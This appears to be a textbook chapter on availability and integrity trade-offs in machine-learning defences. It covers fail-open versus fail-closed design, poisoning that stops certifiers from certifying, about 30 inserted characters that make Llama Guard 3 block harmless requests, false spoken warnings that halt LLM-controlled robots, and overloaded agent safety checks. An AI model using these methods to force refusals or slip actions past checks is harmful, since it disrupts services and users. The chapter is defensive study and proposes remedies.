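When a check is unavailable, a system that fails open carries on without it, while one that fails closed refuses or stops. Failing open protects availability and suits cases where an unchecked input can do little harm, such as a service that labels holiday photographs and keeps working while its attack detector is down. Failing closed protects integrity. A bank that cannot verify a caller's voice should refuse the transfer, even though some honest customers will have to call again.

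For the malware scanner in the section on priorities, suppose that holding back a harmless file costs €20 (an invented figure) and an infection costs €50,000. Failing open is then cheaper only if fewer than about one in 2,500 unscanned files is malicious. The share among all files may well be that low, but attackers choose which files make the scanner time out, and in the earlier example all 15 files that timed out were malicious. An owner should therefore ask whether an attacker can make the check fail, as well as how often it fails by accident. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how attackers can overload the safety checks of language-model agents, which lets actions through unchecked if the system fails open.

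Stopping can be dangerous for a machine that moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state of a humanoid robot as standing still in balance, because the robot would collapse if the safety system cut its power. Engineers have to work out the safe state for each machine and situation before they can decide what the machine should do when it "fails closed".

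*AuthGuard-R* (2026) puts a gate between a language model and the robot it controls. The gate rejects commands with invalid signatures, missing fields or out-of-date information, and also rejects commands if the checking software crashes. This reduces availability, so the system approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. If the gate fails, the robot can still protect people but cannot continue its mission.

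Handing control to a person is another common fallback, but it takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time. *Physical AI* points out that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than its safety margin allows. For a car, this usually means slowing down as soon as it signals the driver to take over.

The fallback also determines what a latency attack achieves. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues argue that if a vehicle stopped safely after a delay like the one SlowTrack causes, it would lose availability instead of colliding. This is a sensible trade for the passengers, but it lets anyone who can delay the camera stop the car.

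### Abstention as a target

An attacker can always cause rejections in a defence that rejects attacks, simply by sending one. This does little damage if it affects only the attacker's own inputs, but it becomes serious if the attacker can put the suspicious pattern into other people's inputs or overload a shared fallback. For example, a sticker on a stop sign affects every passing car. A perfect detector would report the tampering, but none of those cars would get a reading. Work budgets have the same weakness. Bounded queues kept the AESOP traffic camera running by discarding almost all detections.

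In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz studied this problem in systems that abstain whenever they cannot certify an answer. Their certifiers calculate lower and upper bounds on each class's score over all changes of at most ε per pixel, unlike randomized smoothing. The system returns an answer only if the lower bound for the predicted class exceeds the upper bound for every other class.

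The two-input model from the section on adversarial training answers "yes" if its score is above zero. For the example input, the score is 0.4 and can move by up to 3ε. With ε at 0.1, it stays between 0.1 and 0.7, so the system answers. With ε at 0.2, it can range from −0.2 to 1, so the system abstains even if nobody has attacked it.

#### What abstention costs

Let a be the share of inputs on which the model abstains. Some fallbacks always give an answer, but a less accurate one, such as a simpler model or a set of hand-written rules. The accuracy of the whole system is then

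u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback

If the model is 98% accurate and the fallback is 80% accurate, raising the abstention rate from 5% to 90% lowers overall accuracy from 97.1% to 81.8%. These figures, like the review times below, are invented. The real loss may be larger, because the formula uses average accuracies and the model tends to abstain on difficult inputs.

Other fallbacks maintain accuracy but cost more, such as a slower certifier or a human reviewer. The model always runs first, so the average cost per input is

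c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

If a person needs 10 seconds for each review and the model needs only a few milliseconds, the same rise in abstention increases the mean handling time from about 0.5 to 9 seconds per input. For a service with 10,000 inputs a day, the reviewers' daily workload grows from 1.4 hours to 25, which is slightly more than three people can do in an eight-hour day.

An attacker can rarely trigger abstention on every input. If the model abstains on 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones, an attacker needs to control about 94% of the traffic to raise the overall abstention rate to 90%. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker raises it to 14%. Accuracy with the simpler fallback falls only to 95.5%, but human reviewers get almost three times as much work. A fallback with limited capacity can therefore fail long before the drop in accuracy becomes noticeable.

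Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker could put the trigger into a software library that many apps use. Honest developers would then submit apps containing the trigger, and the reviewers would fall behind.

#### How poisoned data prevents certificates

To create such a trigger, Lorenz and colleagues added 1% more images to the training data, each with a small white square in one corner and a random label. The model cannot learn a consistent answer for images with the square, so its scores for different classes are close together and the bounds overlap. The researchers trained models on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using either ordinary training, adversarial training, or training designed to make answers easier to certify.

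| Images and training method | ε | Triggered images certified, clean training data | Triggered images certified, 1% poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.02 | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.02 | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Digits, for certification | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Signs, ordinary | 0.005 | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| Signs, adversarial | 0.005 | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Signs, for certification | 0.005 | 83.0% | 40.8% |

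On images without the square, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. The share of certified answers fell by up to eight points, but by no more than one when the model was trained for certification. As with other backdoors, tests on clean images would probably miss the attack.

The paper's abstract says that 1% poisoned data can reduce certified answers by up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, that figure comes from a stronger attack, in which the attacker trains the model and can choose the loss function. That model still classified 98.6% of triggered digits correctly, but none of its answers could be certified at an ε of 0.05. With poisoned data alone, the largest reported drop is about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, in a separate run with ordinary training.

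For some models, the poisoned data damaged integrity instead. With training for certification and an ε of 0.05, the system still certified 93.6% of triggered digits. But the five models trained this way, one for each value of ε, classified only 8.8% of triggered digits correctly on average. A certificate does not guarantee that an answer is correct, and many of the certified answers must have been wrong.

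Three existing backdoor defences helped little. Two are designed to detect triggers that push inputs towards one class. This trigger does not do that, and they did not detect it. The third removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the share of triggered digits that were certified from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean digits.

The traffic-sign results also show how often such a system abstains when nobody attacks it. Even with training for certification, it failed to certify about one sign in six against changes of little more than one step in 255. A car that asked its driver to take over each time would be almost useless, so it would need another fallback, such as a map. Larger networks did worse, and one with six convolutional layers, trained adversarially, could certify only 20% of ordinary signs against changes of the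 same size.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback has to handle the system's full load, not just the few cases expected from tests on clean data. They also want guarantees on how often an attacker can force a model to abstain. Until those exist, an owner can test the fallback by making the model abstain on every input for an hour. If full capacity is too expensive, the owner should decide in advance which cases to review first and what happens to the rest.

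### Forced refusals by language-model filters

Many services run a separate safety filter that blocks dangerous requests to a language model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for ways to make such filters block harmless requests. In their main attack, the attacker inserts a short text into the template that an app wraps around each user's request. The text looks meaningless but triggers the filter. The attacker could also break the app directly, but refusals are harder to trace because they look like ordinary filter errors.

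An attacker who knew the weights of Meta's Llama Guard 3 could make the filter block more than 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters. When the attacker didn't know the weights, the success rate was between 51% and 87%, depending on where the added text appeared in the request. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has its own safety training, refused at most 15.5% of the requests. Texts designed for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current filters, but they show that resistance can vary greatly between products.

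Llama Guard 3 was also easier to attack this way than the first version of Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers had focused on stopping dangerous requests and neglected the problem of blocking harmless ones. A buyer should therefore ask how often a safeguard makes each kind of error under attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences, one that adds random changes to the request and one that adds protective text. Both made the filter much worse, which then caught fewer than 30% of dangerous requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers instead recommend protecting the user's software against tampering and checking the whole chain by hand when refusals increase. The service can also keep the template on its own server or check it against a signed copy. If a request passes the filter on its own but is blocked inside the template, the template is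 probably at fault.

### Forced stops in robots

A robot that responds to spoken warnings has a similar weakness. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four vision-language models as controllers of a simulated home robot. The models received a picture, a task and a transcript of nearby sounds, into which the attacker inserted a short false warning. With the five most effective warnings and no special defence, the models stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of cases, or 68% on average. Without a false warning, they stopped it in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

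The models were also more likely to stop after several different warnings than after the same one repeated. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence, even though one attacker produced them all. That would be sound if the warnings came from separate sensors. Designers who require two signals before a stop should therefore ensure that one attacker cannot produce both.

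Steinberg and Gal then tried seven sets of instructions, including the one without a defence. Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average stop rate to 12%, but their response to genuine hazards fell below 7%. One model kept acknowledging the warnings instead of working. A test that counted only full stops would have made this defence look successful, because the model stopped in only 10% of cases, but some form of disruption occurred in 98%, 31.5 percentage points more than without an attack.

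They recommend moving the decision outside the language model, for instance by verifying the speaker's voice before transcription or using a separate safety circuit. A motor's temperature sensor could confirm or refute a warning about overheating. They did not test these remedies. A physical stop button should keep working whatever the model outputs, because a person in danger cannot wait for confirmation.

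*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists practical measures for a robot that works close to patients. A fault signal must persist over several measurements before it stops the robot, and a guarded button prevents accidental stops. These measures work against brief glitches and accidental presses, but not against an attacker who can sustain a false signal. The paper also rates a missed stop request "high" and an unintended stop "low", and calls for several stop channels, at least one of them independent of the user interface.

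The restart rule determines how long each false stop lasts. The humanoid robot described earlier stays still until an operator has checked and acknowledged the stop. *Physical AI* mentions a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that lets some robots resume automatically under defined conditions. Suppose a manual restart takes five minutes. Twelve false stops an hour would then keep the robot idle all the time. If it resumed by itself after 10 seconds, the same stops would take up only two minutes of the hour. This difference is a reason to allow automatic restarts after minor stops where the robot can verify that the area is clear, while keeping manual restarts for serious ones.

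### Defences that undo each other

An owner who wants to protect several properties will usually combine defences, and one can make another ineffective. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, developed a quick way to predict such conflicts. They count a pair as conflicting if either defence becomes less effective than it was alone. For two defences applied one after the other, the method asks up to four questions:

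1. Do both work at the same stage, that is, before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2, otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all the training data? If so, it will probably overwrite the earlier one, and they conflict. If not, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

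Some watermarks rely on a weakness that other defences are meant to remove. A company can plant a harmless backdoor in its model and later use it to prove that someone has copied the model. In one experiment, this watermark worked on 99.9% of marked pictures, but on only 10.2% after further training on clean data, which is meant to remove an attacker's backdoors. Adversarial training can also suppress such watermarks. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) tried to resolve such conflicts by accepting a weaker guarantee from one defence, but this either helped too little or required giving up much of the guarantee.

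The method correctly classified seven of eight pairs that other researchers had already tested, and 27 of 30 new ones. Its balanced accuracy across compatible and conflicting pairs was 90% for the known pairs and 81% for the new ones. Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one unexpected conflict, which raised the score for the new pairs to 86%. The simpler rule that defences conflict only if they work at the same stage scored 40% for the known pairs and 36% for the new ones.

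These scores make the method look safer than it is. Before the adjustment, eight of the 30 new pairs conflicted, and the method missed three of them. It gave no false warnings, so an owner can take a predicted conflict seriously. But a prediction that two defences are compatible is only a reason to test them together.

One of the missed conflicts is between adversarial training and pruning, two defences from earlier sections. Duddu and colleagues trained a model adversarially, then pruned it (removed some of its weights) to get rid of possible backdoors. Robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on small pictures of clothing, and from 37.4% to zero on pictures of faces. The researchers suspect that the weights that store backdoors overlap with those that provide robustness, and no combination of settings they tried removed the conflict.

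Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% on the clothing and from 73.4% to 80.3% on the faces, close to that of undefended models. An owner who checked only clean accuracy would have thought pruning had improved the model. Anyone who prunes, compresses or retrains a robust model should therefore repeat the attack tests afterwards.

Other pairs worked well together. Robust accuracy did not fall when the researchers combined adversarial training with software that explains the model's answers, or with a watermark on the answers instead of the model. They also combined three defences successfully in several cases. They tested only two datasets of small images, and left out input filters and the removal of suspicious training data because they considered them too weak. They did not study work budgets, voting or fallbacks.

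The method checks whether each defence still does its own job, not whether it harms another property. A cap on the number of tracked objects can limit delay as intended and still make a vehicle less safe. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, one such cap almost restored normal speed during the TrackFlood attack, but with one detector it admitted only 42% of the detections in unattacked scenes. TrackShield's effect on ordinary traffic depends on its alarm threshold. Without an attack, a conservative setting lowered the tracking score by about one point, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.2 to 14.7.

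Owners therefore need to test the complete system against all their requirements. Four defences allow 16 combinations, but testing six is enough to find most problems: all defences on, all off, and each one off in turn. If robust accuracy or response time improves when one defence is off, that defence is harming the others. For adversarial training or pruning, "off" means testing a version of the model without that step.

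### One roadside camera, configured three times

Suppose a city buys the same roadside camera system for three sites, to count vehicles at a junction, charge drivers in a toll lane and protect children at a school crossing. All numbers here are invented. The camera takes 10 pictures a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. An object detector takes 40 milliseconds, a tracker follows the objects, and a separate model can read number plates. The busiest ordinary picture contains 60 objects.

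| | Junction: availability first | Toll lane: integrity first | School crossing: safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Send a vehicle count every minute to the software that times the traffic lights | Charge the owner of each passing vehicle | Keep cars at a red light while anyone is on the crossing |
| Defences | Caps on work; plate reader off; attack alarms only go into a log | Adversarial training on altered plates; two different plate readers; comparison with the registered make and colour | Camera and radar; adversarial training on patterned clothing; a cap that keeps the objects nearest the crossing |
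| Thresholds | 2,000 candidate boxes, 120 tracked objects and 90 milliseconds per picture | Both readers return the same plate with at least 99% confidence | Both sensors report an empty crossing for a full second, with no picture more than 0.2 seconds late |
| Fallback | Fail open: use the usual count for that time of day | Fail closed: charge nobody until a person has checked the picture | Keep the light red for 20 seconds, or longer if a working sensor still reports someone |
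| Acceptance tests | 3,000 counts in a row arrive within 2 seconds under attack; at most 1% of ordinary counts and 20% of attacked ones come from the fallback | No wrong owner in 30,000 ordinary charges or in 300 passes with altered plates; at most 3% of ordinary passes need a person | No green light for cars in 3,000 runs with a moving dummy on the crossing; at most one needless fallback an hour |
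| Losses accepted | Integrity: false counts during an attack. Safety: no protection for pedestrians | Availability: late or missing charges. Safety: no protection for people in the lane | Availability: longer waits for cars. Integrity: phantom pedestrians can hold the light |

#### Traffic counts at the junction

The junction doesn't need number plates, so switching off the plate reader safely removes the target that takes the most processing time. In the city's measurements, suppression takes 10 milliseconds with 2,000 boxes and tracking takes 20 with 120 objects. The detector takes another 40, for a total of 70 milliseconds, so a picture should normally finish before the 90-millisecond cutoff. The object cap is twice the number of objects in the busiest ordinary scene, so it should hardly ever discard a real car when nobody is attacking.

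An attacker can still fill the picture with phantom cars to simulate a traffic jam. The city limits the damage with a rule outside the model that lets the counts change each green phase by at most 10 seconds. It does not use adversarial training here, because a permanent loss of accuracy would do more harm than occasional false counts.

The acceptance test needs its limit on fallback counts because, without it, a supplier could pass by ignoring the camera and always sending the usual count. Testing 3,000 one-minute counts takes 50 hours. If none is late, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% would be late under the attacks it tried.

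#### Charges in the toll lane

Toll charges are not urgent, so the system can store pictures and take the time to run two plate readers and check the results against the vehicle register. Requiring both readers to agree makes it harder for a driver to disguise a plate as someone else's, but it also lets a driver make the system abstain by fooling just one reader.

The lane handles 2,000 vehicles a day, and 3% of them, or 60, normally need a person to review them. At 30 seconds each, that takes half an hour. The city pays for two hours of review a day, enough for 240 vehicles, so attackers would have to force more than 180 extra reviews a day before a queue builds up. If one does, reviewers start with repeat cases, and charges lapse if nobody has checked them after 14 days, because the city would rather lose that money than bill the wrong person.

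If 30,000 charges contain no errors, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 goes to the wrong owner. Collecting them takes 15 days, and checking them by hand takes 250 hours. The 300 passes with altered plates can rule out only error rates above 1%, so the city should keep checking a sample of charges after launch.

#### The light at the school crossing

At the crossing, either sensor can keep the cars at a red light, so if a pattern on a child's coat hides the child only from the camera, the other sensor can still keep the light red.

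The crossing is 12 metres wide, so a person walking at 0.8 metres a second needs 15 seconds. The 20-second fallback leaves a five-second margin. Most people cross faster, and the light normally changes after about 10 seconds. An attacker who keeps delaying the camera adds roughly 10 seconds to each red phase. With 40 red phases an hour, cars lose almost seven minutes of every hour, a delay the city accepts.

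Holding the light red indefinitely would not be safe either, because drivers would eventually ignore it. If a sensor still reports a person after 60 seconds, the light changes to flashing amber, which tells drivers to give way, and an operator gets the live picture. A poster of a pedestrian can therefore delay traffic until someone removes it. If both sensors fail at once, a person who needs more than 20 seconds to cross still has no protection.

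The dummy tests should include slow walkers, low sun, patterned clothing, delayed pictures and the loss of either sensor. The city should then repeat the tests with phantom pedestrians and measure how long the cars wait.
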